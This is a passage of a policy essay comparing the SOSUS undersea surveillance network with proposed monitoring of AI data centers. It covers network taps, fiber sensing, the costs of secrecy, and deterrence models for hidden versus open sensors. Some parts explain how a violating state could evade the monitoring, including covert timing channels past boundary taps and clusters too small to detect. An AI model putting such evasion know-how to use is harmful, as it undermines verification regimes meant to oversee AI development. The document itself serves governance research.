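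If a sensor transmits only when it detects something, its silence could mean either that there is nothing to detect or that it has broken down. Regular messages confirming that it still works would resolve this but would require more transmissions. These messages would not help if the other side had found the sensor and was controlling what it measured.

A cable carries a sensor's data without radio, but it also connects the sensor to whoever reads it, so a person who finds one end can follow it to the other. SOSUS cables ran through deep water to guarded stations on friendly soil. If the sensor were on a rival's territory, whoever read it would have to be there too, or the cable would have to connect to a network the rival controls.

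Storing the data avoids both problems, but the data arrives late. In the 1970s US Navy divers attached a recorder to a Soviet military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, and submarines had to return to collect the tapes. The operation ended after a former National Security Agency employee sold the secret to the Soviet Union in 1980. Such a delay could matter a great deal for AI, because someone who collects the data every three months might learn of a 29-day training run two months after it ended.

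The sensor also needs power. One that draws one watt uses nearly 9 kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as 35 kilograms of lithium batteries hold. Solar panels or a connection to the mains would make the sensor easier to find.

### Wired monitoring by consent

At a declared data center, the verifier can openly use a wire and take power from the building. Trust is the harder problem, because the wire runs through a building the other side owns.

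Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device for such sites. Analog sensors would record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, and the verifier would check whether the readings fit the operator's declared work, though this inference has its own difficulties. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Most of these devices could be added to existing clusters, but the most thorough taps would require redesigning the hardware next to the chips.

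For the smallest margin of error, the verifier might need one device for every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, using one device for each rack of 72 chips would reduce the number of devices to about 1,400. Baker and colleagues consider this less precise option acceptable if a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm.

The operator would worry that the devices could be used for spying, and the verifier would worry about tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design. The operator could scan the devices, take a random sample apart, and physically limit what they transmit. The verifier could put them in enclosures that show whether they have been opened, and inspect some of these regularly. Baker and colleagues still expect that a determined state could get around such devices until research advances substantially.

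Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, estimates what taps would cost at different points.

| Location of the taps | What passes through | Cost as a share of the data center's |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with the outside world | Instructions, user requests, results | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, saved models | 0.3–0.5% |
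| Network between chips | Intermediate results during training | 0.2–1.5% |

The boundary is cheap to monitor because relatively little data crosses it. In Cankaya's example, a unit of 256 chips serving users produces 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes each, including formatting, this comes to

385,000 × 250 × 8 = 0.77 billion bits a second

A data center with 200,000 chips would have nearly 800 such units and send out about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya estimates that tapping even 100 times that traffic would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. These would cost $885,000 in total, compared with $9.3 billion for xAI's first Colossus data center. The estimate covers materials but not guards, inspections or development.

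Like SOSUS cable, the technology has a commercial precedent. Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic with precise timestamps. But stock exchanges don't have to defend their equipment against a foreign government that controls the building.

Taps inside the data center face greater obstacles. Light in a fiber is fairly easy to split, but short links inside a rack often use copper, and a tap can't passively split the signal in a copper cable. Google can link more than 9,000 of its chips into one group, so if the taps covered only the traffic between groups, an entire frontier training run could take place inside one group without passing a tap.

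A violator might also hide messages in the timing or formatting of ordinary traffic at the boundary. Cankaya roughly estimates that such a channel could carry about 100 bits a second even after countermeasures, and calls this the most important unknown for boundary taps. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take about 5,000 years to smuggle out, but a 10-kilobyte file of instructions could get in within a quarter of an hour. Boundary taps would therefore be much better at preventing a violator from secretly removing a model than from secretly sending an order to train one.

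*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a companion working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, proposes that the taps send the verifier only hashes. These are short codes calculated from the data that change if the data changes. The operator would keep the raw traffic. Later, the verifier could choose some hashes at random and have the matching data checked in a sealed facility on the site. If the operator cut off the taps, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped arriving.

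The operator would also receive a copy of every bit the taps send out and could recalculate the hashes to check that they contain no stolen secrets. This copy makes the device acceptable to the operator, whereas the Navy would never have given the Soviet Union a copy of its hydrophone signals.

### Telephone fiber as a line of sensors

Distributed acoustic sensing could save a verifier from laying new cable. It turns an ordinary optical fiber into a long row of vibration sensors. A device called an interrogator, connected to one end, sends laser light into the fiber, and tiny imperfections in the glass scatter some of it back. Vibrations stretch the fiber slightly and change the returning light. In the simplest version, the interrogator sends short pulses and works out the position from the delay:

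d = vt / 2

where d is the distance along the fiber, v the speed of light in the glass (about 200,000 kilometers a second) and t the time until the light returns. Light from 80 kilometers away returns after 0.8 milliseconds. The interrogator must wait that long between pulses, so it can send at most 1,250 a second. This is enough to record vibrations up to about 600 Hz, which includes the 100 Hz hum of a large fan.

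Many telecom cables contain unused, or "dark," fibers that could be used for distributed acoustic sensing. The technique has helped find more than 100 water leaks in England, saving two million liters a day, according to *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026). Commercial systems reach up to 170 kilometers, according to *Distributed acoustic sensing for ocean applications* (2025), but the amplifiers on most long undersea cables block the returning light. In *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks*, Awwad, Freire Hermelo and colleagues (2026) describe a test on an 80-kilometer link that kept carrying ordinary data with no loss of performance.

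Some evidence also suggests that fiber can pick up the kind of machinery that data centers use. In *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Environmental Monitoring, and Newtonian Noise Mitigation* (2025), a dark fiber in the tunnel of a German X-ray laser recorded ventilation equipment switching on and off. The fans produced steady, narrow tones, much like those of a submarine. But the fiber ran on a rack inside the facility, so the result is weak evidence of what a cable under a nearby street could detect.

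Nuclear monitoring is a closer parallel. Willis, Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Comprehensive Monitoring of Reactor Operations with Fiber Optics*, used the existing fiber at a research reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to sense sound and vibration inside. *Monitoring of Industrial Facilities With Telecom Fiber Optics* (2019) extended the measurements to a neighboring processing plant. Fiber also runs into every large data center, so a similar arrangement could put sensors at the building. In both Oak Ridge cases, however, the laboratory was monitoring its own facility.

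Results also depend on how the cable is laid. Awwad and colleagues tested a cable more than a kilometer long in Lannion, France, most of it underground. Where it lay on the surface, the vibration signals from neighboring sections of fiber matched much less closely. The team could not control or check how well the cable touched the ground.

City networks are also hard to use because they branch toward individual buildings, and an interrogator needs an unbroken fiber. Cohen and Lellouch (2026), in *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Urban Monitoring*, therefore model small, cheap interrogators that could each cover a single street. With a sensing radius of 600 meters for general activity, 74 of them would cover 91.5 percent of the population of Paris. These interrogators are still in development, and Cohen and Lellouch warn that the fiber belongs to many companies and public bodies, whose maps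 of it are often inaccurate.

An 80-kilometer fiber that could sense the same 600 meters to either side would cover about 96 square kilometers. To search an area the size of China, a monitor would need roughly 100,000 such fibers, and it isn't clear that any of them could recognize a data center from 600 meters away.

Access would be an even bigger obstacle to covert use. Someone has to connect an interrogator to the fiber, power it and get the data out, and a network operator in a rival state would be unlikely to allow that. In a friendly third country, an operator could lend a dark fiber that passes a suspect site, and might be able to do so without the site's tenant knowing.

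### Seabed networks today

The US Navy still listens from the seabed, with centers at Dam Neck and Whidbey Island. China is working on its own network, according to Naval News' *Russia’s Harmony Network*. The most detailed recent reporting concerns Harmony, a Russian seabed network in the Arctic. The Washington Post described it on 23 October 2025, according to Adnkronos' *Russia has acquired Western technology to protect nuclear submarine fleet* (2025).

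Harmony's sensors are meant to detect foreign submarines that approach Russia's missile submarines in the Barents Sea. The network appears to form an arc from Murmansk past Novaya Zemlya to Franz Josef Land. Naval News reports that journalists inferred this layout from the movements of three survey ships since 2016. A line from Norway's North Cape to Svalbard would give Russia earlier warning, but the network may need shore stations and both ends would be on Norwegian territory, so access to the coast still limits where a state can put its arrays more than 70 years after Eleuthera.

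Building the network left a long record of purchases. *Russia secretly acquired Western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, traces them to Mostrello, a company in Cyprus with secret links to a Russian defense contractor. For about a decade, Mostrello and its partners bought more than $50 million worth of equipment from more than 50 companies, including sonars, underwater robots and hundreds of miles of fiber-optic cable. Some of the ships that installed the equipment were presented as commercial or research vessels.

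The purchases raised little suspicion at first, partly because Mostrello was not under sanctions. Western governments began a full investigation only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States sanctioned the company in October 2024, and a German court convicted a trader who had bought equipment through it. The seabed sensors sent their data by wire, but the purchases left invoices in Cyprus. Journalists reconstructed the network from the court files and leaked company records.

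## How SOSUS was kept secret, and what the secrecy cost

The U.S. Navy left a shorter paper trail than Russia did with Harmony, because it bought most of SOSUS from a single American telephone group, whose installers held special clearances. But the Navy still had to explain the fenced buildings on remote coasts, the cable ships working offshore and why thousands of sailors couldn't talk about their jobs.

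### Four separate secrets

The Navy was hiding several facts at once, and each would have helped the Soviet Union in a different way.

| What the Navy hid | Main protection | What the Soviet Union could gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| That a network existed | The name Project Caesar and a cover story | A general reason to make submarines quieter |
| Where the arrays lay | Access only for those who needed to know | Areas to avoid and cables to cut |
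| How well they heard | Clearances, and restraint in acting on contacts | The speed and noise level at which a submarine could escape |
| Which submarines they had found | Coded reports that hid their source | The boats and habits that were easiest to detect |

Even the name SOSUS was classified. From 1952 the Navy publicly referred to the work of building and installing the system as "Caesar." It called the shore stations Naval Facilities, a name that could mean almost anything, and placed them under commands called Oceanographic System Atlantic and Oceanographic System Pacific. The sailors who read the LOFAR paper were called Ocean Systems Technicians. The name SOSUS occasionally leaked, as in 1974, when a contractor printed it in an unclassified handbook.

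IUSSCAA's *SOSUS Unclassified Cover Story* reproduces the official explanation. According to this story, the Navy found after the Second World War that Germany had known more about the oceans than the United States had, so it needed constant surveys of temperature, salinity and currents. Ships were slow and often busy elsewhere, so shore stations collected some of the data instead. The story also explained details that might look odd in a research program. The stations had fast links to a headquarters because the fleet wanted ocean data in real time, and the headquarters reported to fleet commanders because the data was important for hunting submarines.

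The cover story was good because so much of it was true. It correctly described the work as naval, acoustic and connected with antisubmarine warfare, and left out only that the stations were listening for submarines, which an attentive reader could have guessed.

A cover story alone could not protect the buildings, so each station had an outer fence with a guarded gate, and a double fence around the building where the cables ended. Some people who worked at a station could not enter that building. The Navy trained its first operators at Key West behind a green door, and "Green Door" became a nickname for the whole program. Congress heard little more than the public did. When the Navy asked senators for money for recreation buildings at Cape Hatteras in 1963, it described the station as supporting air and missile defense.

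When SOSUS found a submarine, the fleet received a form filled with codes that reported the contact without revealing the source of the information.

### The bombers of August 1978

Acting on a secret sensor's detections can expose it. If American ships had appeared above every submarine that SOSUS detected, Soviet captains would soon have worked out its range. The Navy sent aircraft after many contacts, but at least once the United States reportedly held back to avoid exposing the system.

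Newsweek described the episode in January 1981. In August 1978, listening devices at several secret Navy installations showed two Yankee-class missile submarines leaving their usual patrol areas, 1,200 miles out in the Atlantic, and approaching the coast. The closer they came, the less time bombers at nearby Strategic Air Command bases would have to take off before a missile arrived. Chasing the submarines would have revealed how closely the Navy could track them, so Strategic Air Command instead put more bombers on ready alert, assuming the Soviet Union would notice. When the submarines did not withdraw, it dispersed bombers to bases as far away as Texas. The submarines then returned to their usual areas and had not come so close again by the time the article appeared.

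The public evidence that the dispersal worked is one short magazine item, published more than two years after the event. It contains no proof that the bombers caused the withdrawal and nothing from the Soviet side. The Soviets may have been testing the American reaction, or the submarines may have finished an exercise. The dispersal could work as a warning only if the Soviets realized that the Americans had noticed the submarines, so it could at most hide how precisely the U.S. Navy was tracking them. Even that may no longer have been a secret, since by 1978 a spy ring had been selling the Navy's codes to Moscow for about ten years.

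### A secret from the rest of the Navy

The secrecy also kept SOSUS from people who could have used it. In *The Navy's Best-Kept Secret*, Maskell (2001), a naval commander who had been operations officer at the Whidbey Island station, asks why the system lost so much of its funding after the Cold War. She recalls that in 1994 submariners still did not believe the system could detect them. The staff would ask which boat they came from and bring out LOFAR records of it. During budget reviews, officials thought the arrays could detect only Soviet submarines, and someone had to explain that a hydrophone picks up anything that makes a noise. Captain John Parrish, who worked in the system from 1968 to 1993, told Maskell he had fought such ignorance for his whole career.

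The reports were also hard to use because they were coded. Reading one meant looking up codes line by line, and nobody had time for that during an operation. When the system began sending liaison officers to destroyer staffs, the officers found that ships were ignoring its reports completely. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the system started to report by voice radio and through a computer display that ships already used. According to Maskell, the fleet then began to value the information, but the budget cuts were already under way.

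From 1989 to 1993 the surveillance system's budget fell by about 60 percent, while the Navy's total budget fell by about 22 percent. In December 1993 the Navy announced that it would cut $753 million from the SOSUS budget over the next five years. It put the Pacific arrays on "hot standby", which meant their data still came ashore but nobody was routinely assigned to look at it.

Secrecy also made an improvement look like a decline. Only people with access knew that the arrays of many closed stations were still working through data relays. Everyone else saw a system that seemed to be shutting down and wondered why the Navy should pay for it.

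Secrecy was only one cause of the cuts, however, and probably not the main one. The Soviet Union had collapsed. The document defining the system's purpose was out of date, and the Navy did not sign a new one until March 1995. The office that paid for the system also paid for submarines, and preferred them. In 1973, when the system was at least as secret, congressional auditors called it a "force-multiplier" and recommended a larger budget and more staff. Auditors with access could evidently see the value of SOSUS as long as there was an enemy to listen for. Maskell also relied heavily on interviews with people who had made their careers in the system and had reason to resent the cuts. The Naval Submarine League has published a similar complaint, that the reductions were driven by numbers, with little attention to keeping capability.

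The lost expertise has been hard to rebuild. Maskell estimates that an analyst needs seven to ten years to become competent. In 1997 the Navy merged the analysts' specialty into the general sonar branch. DefenseScoop's *IG report spotlights Navy staffing strains impacting undersea surveillance* (2026) reports that an inspector general found the Navy still lacks a sustainable workforce of these analysts. The inspector general revisited the subject because the Navy had not resolved two recommendations from a 2022 review.

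### American submarines in the Soviet file

The submarine force did not share its own secrets with SOSUS. American submarines were watching the Soviet base at Petropavlovsk, on the Pacific coast, when a new SOSUS station opened at Adak, in the Aleutian Islands, in December 1962. Rule (2013), in *NAVFAC ADAK, Ancient History*, recalls that Adak sent its contacts to the regional commander in Alaska, who did not know what to do with them and passed them widely up the chain of command. Some of the contacts were the American submarines, so their positions reached many people who were not supposed to have them. The Pacific submarine command was furious, and the Navy changed the reporting procedure at once. Rule does not make clear whether Adak had mistaken the submarines for Soviet ones.

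A clearer mistake came in 1973, when Rule visited Adak and asked to see recent recordings of interest. The staff showed him signatures that the Pacific headquarters had identified as Soviet and was about to publish at the secret level. He told them every one was American, but neither Adak nor the headquarters believed him. Then one of the submarines happened to put in at Adak with a medical emergency. Two analysts went aboard and compared the ship's log with their contacts, and the speeds and positions matched exactly. The headquarters dropped its plan to publish.

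This is one participant's recollection, posted 40 years later, and it reflects well on him. But the mechanism is believable. Analysts learned to recognize submarines from a library of known signatures, so an American boat filed as Soviet would have misled every station that used the library. The analysts could have avoided the error if they had known where American submarines had been, but the submarine force kept that from them.

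### John Walker and the quieter submarines

The most damaging leak came from John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who had never worked in SOSUS. *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*, a 1985 press report, describes him repairing coding machines in 1963 and serving as a radioman on two missile submarines until 1967. He sold the Soviet Union the settings for the machines that encrypted naval messages. Prosecutors first dated his spying from 1965, though the usual date is now late 1967. After he left the Navy in 1976, he continued spying through others, notably his friend Jerry Whitworth, until his arrest in May 1985. The fences and the green door could not prevent this leak, because reports about submarines had to travel over the Navy's communications.

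*A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study of the 1983 war scare, concludes that Walker greatly improved Soviet ability to read American naval messages. Some of those messages presumably showed how often and how accurately the Navy was tracking Soviet submarines. Howard goes further and calls the quieting of two later classes of attack submarine, the Victor III and the Akula, the "direct result" of SOSUS information that Walker and Whitworth leaked. He writes that before the leak, American intelligence believed the Soviet submarine force had little idea how exposed it was.

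The effect at sea was serious, whatever caused it. In a Pacific exercise in the mid-1980s, an American submarine imitating the noise and tactics of a Soviet Victor III was the only vessel to get through a carrier group's defenses. Howard considers the Akula quiet enough to evade SOSUS.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1967 | Usual date for the start of Walker's spying |
| 1972 | Victor II enters service |
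| 1976 | New Delta-class missile submarines disappoint American analysts, who had predicted quiet ones |
| 1978 | Victor III enters service |
| About 1982–84 | Toshiba delivers milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard |
| End of 1984 | First Akula enters service |
| May 1985 | The FBI arrests Walker |

These dates are consistent with Howard's explanation. About ten years passed between Walker's first sales and the Victor III, a plausible time for a navy to change its priorities, design a submarine and build it. According to one common account, the Soviet Union stopped building Victor IIs after seven because its spies had learned how easily the Americans could follow these submarines.

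But Howard takes the claim from an earlier American article and offers no Soviet evidence for it. Soviet designers were already working on noise, since the Victor II had some of its machinery isolated, according to published descriptions. If the leak had caused a general campaign against noise, the Delta missile submarines of 1976 should have been quieter too, but they were not. Perhaps quieting them mattered less, because their long-range missiles let them stay in home waters.

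The Soviets had other ways to learn that their submarines were loud. In March 1968 the Soviet missile submarine K-129 sank northwest of Hawaii. Soviet searchers could not find it, but the Americans did, with the help of SOSUS. In 1975 newspapers revealed that the CIA had raised part of it from the seabed, and Soviet admirals could draw conclusions from that about American hydrophones. North Korea may also have captured SOSUS material with the intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* in January 1968, according to the log by Castillo and colleagues.

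The American case shows that a navy can start quieting its submarines without help from a spy. According to Rule (2015), in *The SOSUS System A Personal Perspective of the Early Years*, the submarine force learned from SOSUS how loud its boats were and wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union could hear them just as well. That mistake gave quieting a higher priority.

Another explanation for the Soviet improvement is better machinery. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, broke Western export controls by selling the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape propellers very precisely. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the controllers. When the sales became public in 1987, American politicians blamed them for the quieter submarines. But the machines arrived too late to explain the first Victor IIIs, which had already been at sea for several years. The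 first Akula's design must have been settled before then too, although the machines could have improved its propeller and those of later boats. The machines also don't explain the other main improvement, which was mounting noisy equipment on rafts that isolated it from the hull.

Walker's information probably made quieting more urgent and may have helped Soviet designers decide how much was enough. They could learn from it that their submarines were loud, but they still needed engineers and machine tools to make them quieter. The public evidence doesn't support calling the quieting a "direct result" of his spying.

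### An open secret with valuable details

NOSI's *The American Sound Surveillance System*, an abstract of a history by Gary Weir, describes SOSUS as invisible for half a century. The hydrophones did stay hidden that long, but their existence did not stay secret. McNamara acknowledged it in the late 1960s, and Military Periscope mentions reports of it in Soviet magazines. For its last two decades, the cover story confused the American fleet more than the Soviet one.

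A Soviet captain had to cross the ocean whether or not he knew the arrays existed, so that knowledge was of limited use to him. It would have been far more useful to learn that they had followed his boat for three weeks at 12 knots and lost it whenever it slowed to 6. Soviet intelligence was still paying for such details in 1988, when Canadian police arrested Stephen Ratkai, a Hungarian-Canadian who had been trying to buy information about the station at Argentia. The officer he was dealing with, Donna Geiger, was working for American and Canadian counterintelligence. She later commanded the Whidbey Island station.

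The value of keeping the details secret is harder to measure. The public acknowledgement and the start of Walker's spying came within a few years of each other, so nobody can observe how the Soviet Union would have behaved knowing that SOSUS existed but not how well it worked.

The U.S. Navy now makes little effort to hide that its undersea surveillance systems exist, but it still keeps details about them secret. It openly describes its surveillance command and says that it uses fixed, mobile and deployable systems. Reuters' *U.S. revives Cold War submarine spy program to counter China* had to rely on three unnamed people for its account of how the Navy is overhauling them.

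### What a network near data centers could hide

The existence of a network for watching data centers would be hard to keep secret. Think tanks already publicly recommend this kind of monitoring, so a rival has good reason to expect it. The government would also have to tell some legislators, and probably some allies. Denying that the network existed would therefore gain little, and the Navy's experience suggests it would confuse the government's own officials.

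Sensors monitoring a computing site would be much easier to find than SOSUS arrays were. A Soviet officer couldn't work out where the hydrophones were from his submarine's position, since they could be 1,000 kilometers away in any direction. A government knows where its own hidden cluster is, so if a sensor has to be within 10 kilometers, it needs to search only about 314 square kilometers, or about 3 if the sensor has to be within 1 kilometer. Commercial satellites can photograph any construction near the site, and AI systems can compare years of such images with customs records and company filings, so much of the sorting that went into reconstructing Harmony now takes little effort.

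Contractors add to the risk. A simple model shows how quickly it grows. If n people know a secret for t years, and each has a chance p of leaking it in any year, then

chance of no leak = (1 − p)^(n × t)

Suppose each person has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the secret in any year. With 4,000 people, about the peak staff of the undersea system, the chance of keeping the secret for ten years is 2 percent. With 100 people it is 90 percent. The real chance of a leak is unknown and differs from person to person, but the number of people clearly matters. AI-assisted analysis could reduce that number by doing much of the work that once needed thousands of trained sailors. It would also collect the results in a few computer systems, and anyone who broke into one of them would get everything. Walker gave the Soviets similarly broad access when he sold them the keys to the Navy's encrypted messages.

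Sensor quality might stay secret for longer, but a rival could estimate much of it. The Soviet Union had no network like SOSUS, so it could not easily find out how its submarines sounded from across an ocean. A government with a hidden cluster, however, can fly a thermal camera over it or buy a satellite image of it, and see roughly what a foreign agency would see. This would not reveal the capabilities of the agency's best satellites or software, but careless use can. In August 2019 President Trump posted a classified photograph of an Iranian launch site, and amateurs worked out from the shadows which American satellite had taken it. Outside analysts estimated that the satellite could show details about 10 centimeters across.

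The list of sites already found would be the easiest secret to keep, as long as nobody acted on it. A small team could hold the list, and the watched government would have no sign that a particular building was on it. An accusation or an inspection would reveal that the monitor knew about that site, and might also reveal how the monitor had found it.

A leak about which data centers a monitoring system can detect would do harm much sooner than the leaks about SOSUS did. The Soviet Union took about a decade to get from Walker's first sales to the Victor III. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in about four months, so a government that learned what size of cluster escaped detection could keep its next data center to that size.

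## Whether an agreement gains from hidden coverage

The U.S. Navy used SOSUS to track Soviet submarines so that it could sink them if a war began, and no treaty limited where they could go. The Navy never had to prove a detection to another government, and it did not want Soviet captains to change their habits. The parties to an AI agreement, by contrast, would want to deter governments from building secret training clusters. If a government built one anyway, the parties would have to convince others that it had.

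Military planners know that these aims conflict. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) quotes Robert Work, a deputy secretary of defense: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." A state might also want to find a rival's computing without any agreement. Teague and colleagues mention strategies that rely on deterring a rival's AI development, which require knowing where its computers are. SOSUS-style secrecy makes more sense for that purpose than for a treaty.

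### The case for hiding the sensors

The argument for monitoring an agreement covertly is that a government planning to cheat can avoid only the sensors it knows about, so hidden coverage will catch more cheating than open coverage of the same size.

Suppose a country has ten regions where a cluster could be built, and the monitor has enough sensors for three. If the monitor publishes which three it covers, a cheater builds in one of the other seven and the chance of detection is zero. Keeping the list secret forces the cheater to guess, which raises the chance to 30 percent.

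A country can avoid a known sensor only if it has somewhere else to go. If the monitor had covered all ten regions, secrecy would have added nothing, just as it mattered little at the Greenland gap. A data center can be built almost anywhere with enough power, and ground sensors could cover only a small part of a large country, so keeping the sensors' locations secret would help a great deal.

A cheat can take precautions even against sensors it hasn't found. If it builds a cluster small enough to look like a supermarket from above, cameras used to spot cooling towers won't identify it, whether or not the cheat knows about them. Hidden coverage makes it harder to find an unmonitored location, but it doesn't stop the cheat from keeping a site too small to recognize.

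The need for hidden coverage might also be temporary. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a regime tracked every new chip from the factory into a monitored building, it would have to search for hidden computing only at the start, because no new chips could reach hidden sites. A network is easier to keep secret for two years than for forty. However, they also conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute threshold falls. Of the eight proposed agreements they compare, six include satellite surveillance and only one includes geophysical sensing, the category closest to SOSUS.

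Another possible advantage of secrecy is that the monitor can choose what to do about a violation it detects. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, argues that publicizing a violation can weaken an agreement. Other states may conclude that cheating is common and carries little shame, or they may feel threatened and start cheating too. Declassified documents show that American leaders obscured some violations of the nuclear rules when they thought they could not reverse the violations and expected other states to follow. With a public network, everyone would see the violation at once. But Carnegie and Carson add that frequent concealment can undermine confidence in enforcement. In an agreement between two rivals, a state that hid the other's violation would also have little reason to keep complying.

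### What a cheat expects

Hidden coverage may catch more cheating, but an agreement does better if fewer governments cheat. Whether a government cheats depends on the chance of detection it expects, which can be very different from the actual chance.

Let G be what a government gains if its cheating goes undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of detection that it believes in. On average it expects

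(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive, so that cheating looks worthwhile, whenever

p < G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 4, a government expects to gain from building a secret cluster only if it thinks the chance of detection is below 20 percent. Suppose a hidden network would find 60 percent of secret clusters, but the government puts the chance at 10 percent. It expects a payoff of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so it builds the cluster. The true expected payoff is 0.4 − 2.4 = −2, but there is still a 40 percent chance that the cluster goes undetected and the other side suffers. An open network that found only 30 percent of secret clusters would have prevented the attempt, because the government would have known that the chance of detection was above 20 percent.

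The next table applies the same numbers to ten governments that are all tempted to cheat.

| Network (illustrative) | True chance of detection | Believed chance | Governments that cheat | Average number caught | Average number not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and unsuspected | 60% | 10% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Open | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open but weak | 15% | 15% | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Successful bluff | 10% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

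A hidden network could still deter a government that merely suspects it exists. Suppose the government puts the chance of detection at 60 percent if the network is real and 10 percent if it is not, and thinks there is a chance w that it is real. Its overall estimate is 0.6w + 0.1(1 − w), which reaches 20 percent when w is 20 percent, so a one-in-five suspicion is enough. This is the best reply to the objection that secret sensors cannot deter, and it suits a network that is an open secret, as SOSUS was for its last two decades. It works less well against a government that is optimistic about its ability to hide things.

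The chance of detection needed to deter cheating also depends on the stakes. If G equals L, detection has to be at least 50 percent likely, and if G is 20 and L is 4, it has to be 83 percent likely. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay that applies the history of arms control to AI, Daley (2026) warns that a large enough lead in frontier AI might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage. G would then be enormous, and hardly any network could deter cheating. The argument for hidden sensors would be strongest in that case, because the other side could only hope to catch the cheat in time to respond. The sensors would have to work quickly, since Daley counts a detection that comes after the developer has trained and copied the model as information rather than a warning.

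Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out a more complete version of this calculation. In their model one state may arm in secret, and the other watches using only its own means. If the cost of the secret project is small enough to ignore, a deal can hold when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × B

where λ is the chance that the project succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the other state detects it in that period, S what the two sides together gain by having a deal, and B what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished. Rearranged, the condition is

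τ ≥ λ(B/S − 1) / (1 − λ)

If B is four times S, a project with a 5 percent chance of success in each period requires a 16 percent chance of detection. At 10 percent the requirement rises to 33 percent, and at 20 percent to 75 percent. Fast projects therefore need much closer monitoring, which is a problem for AI because a large data center can be built in months. The model also assumes that both states know the value of τ. A state deciding whether to cheat would not take into account an improvement in monitoring that it never learned about.

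The historical cases in the paper fit this assumption. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build in open yards, and everyone knew that spies and newspapers would notice. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. In both successes, each side watched the other without its help but did not need to hide that it was watching.

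### Evidence that only one side can see

A state that detects a violation with a secret sensor has to decide whether to tell anyone. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to expose violations but fear revealing how they found them. An international organization can help by receiving intelligence in confidence and acting on it. The paper's evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. As the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Other things were changing in those years too, so better protection may not be the only cause. The arrangement also lets the best-informed states quietly influence whom the agency investigates.

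An organization that accepts secret evidence also takes a risk. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers sharing intelligence essential to effective verification but dangerous for both intelligence agencies and inspectors. In 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked graph that supposedly showed Iranian calculations for a nuclear bomb, and physicists soon found errors in it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, warned that careless use of such material would seriously damage the IAEA's credibility. The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker finds that these tips appear irreplaceable in the search for undeclared nuclear facilities, but that an accusation based entirely on them would not be credible.

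Recordings from a hidden sensor would be especially weak evidence, because one government would have built the device, placed it, and controlled the data. The accused could say that this government had fabricated the recordings. Giving outsiders enough detail to rule this out would reveal the sensor.

A state could avoid the problem by using the secret detection only to decide where to look. It could then buy a commercial satellite image of the site and publish that, without explaining why it had looked there. This would work for a large cluster, but a photograph of a small one would prove nothing, and a monitor would need hidden sensors most for small clusters.

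### If the other side finds a sensor

The other side will probably find some of the sensors in a large hidden network. If each of 1,000 devices has a one in 1,000 chance of being found in a year, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. With 100 devices, the chance is about 10 percent in a year and 63 percent over ten years.

Discoveries of covert surveillance have done varying amounts of diplomatic damage. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, two weeks before a summit in Paris where President Eisenhower hoped to make progress on a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev demanded an apology and the summit collapsed. The Soviet Union found the American recorder on its cable in the Sea of Okhotsk around 1981, and talks on intermediate-range missiles still opened in November 1981. Governments expect some spying and can often tolerate it. The U-2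 case was harder to ignore because it was public and because the United States had first denied it.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how spying can undermine verification. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the international inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections of presidential palaces and of Saddam Hussein's personal security office. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The inspectors had already left when the press reported in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections for eavesdropping, and the United Nations replaced their commission at the end of that year. The spying was not the only reason the inspections failed, but it gave Iraq a good reason to obstruct them even though it had suspended its weapons programs.

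Coe and Vaynman consider this a general problem and call it the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating but not so much that it exposes the watched state to attack. Negotiators can sometimes reduce this trade-off. For the 1987 missile treaty, American officials dropped their demand to inspect anywhere at any time and instead proposed a sensor at one factory. The sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

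Daley argues that AI monitoring should have "filterability", meaning that the watched state can check what a monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on. A hidden sensor cannot offer this reassurance. A government that discovers a device near its data center cannot check whether it recorded military work on the chips inside or only whether the building was running.

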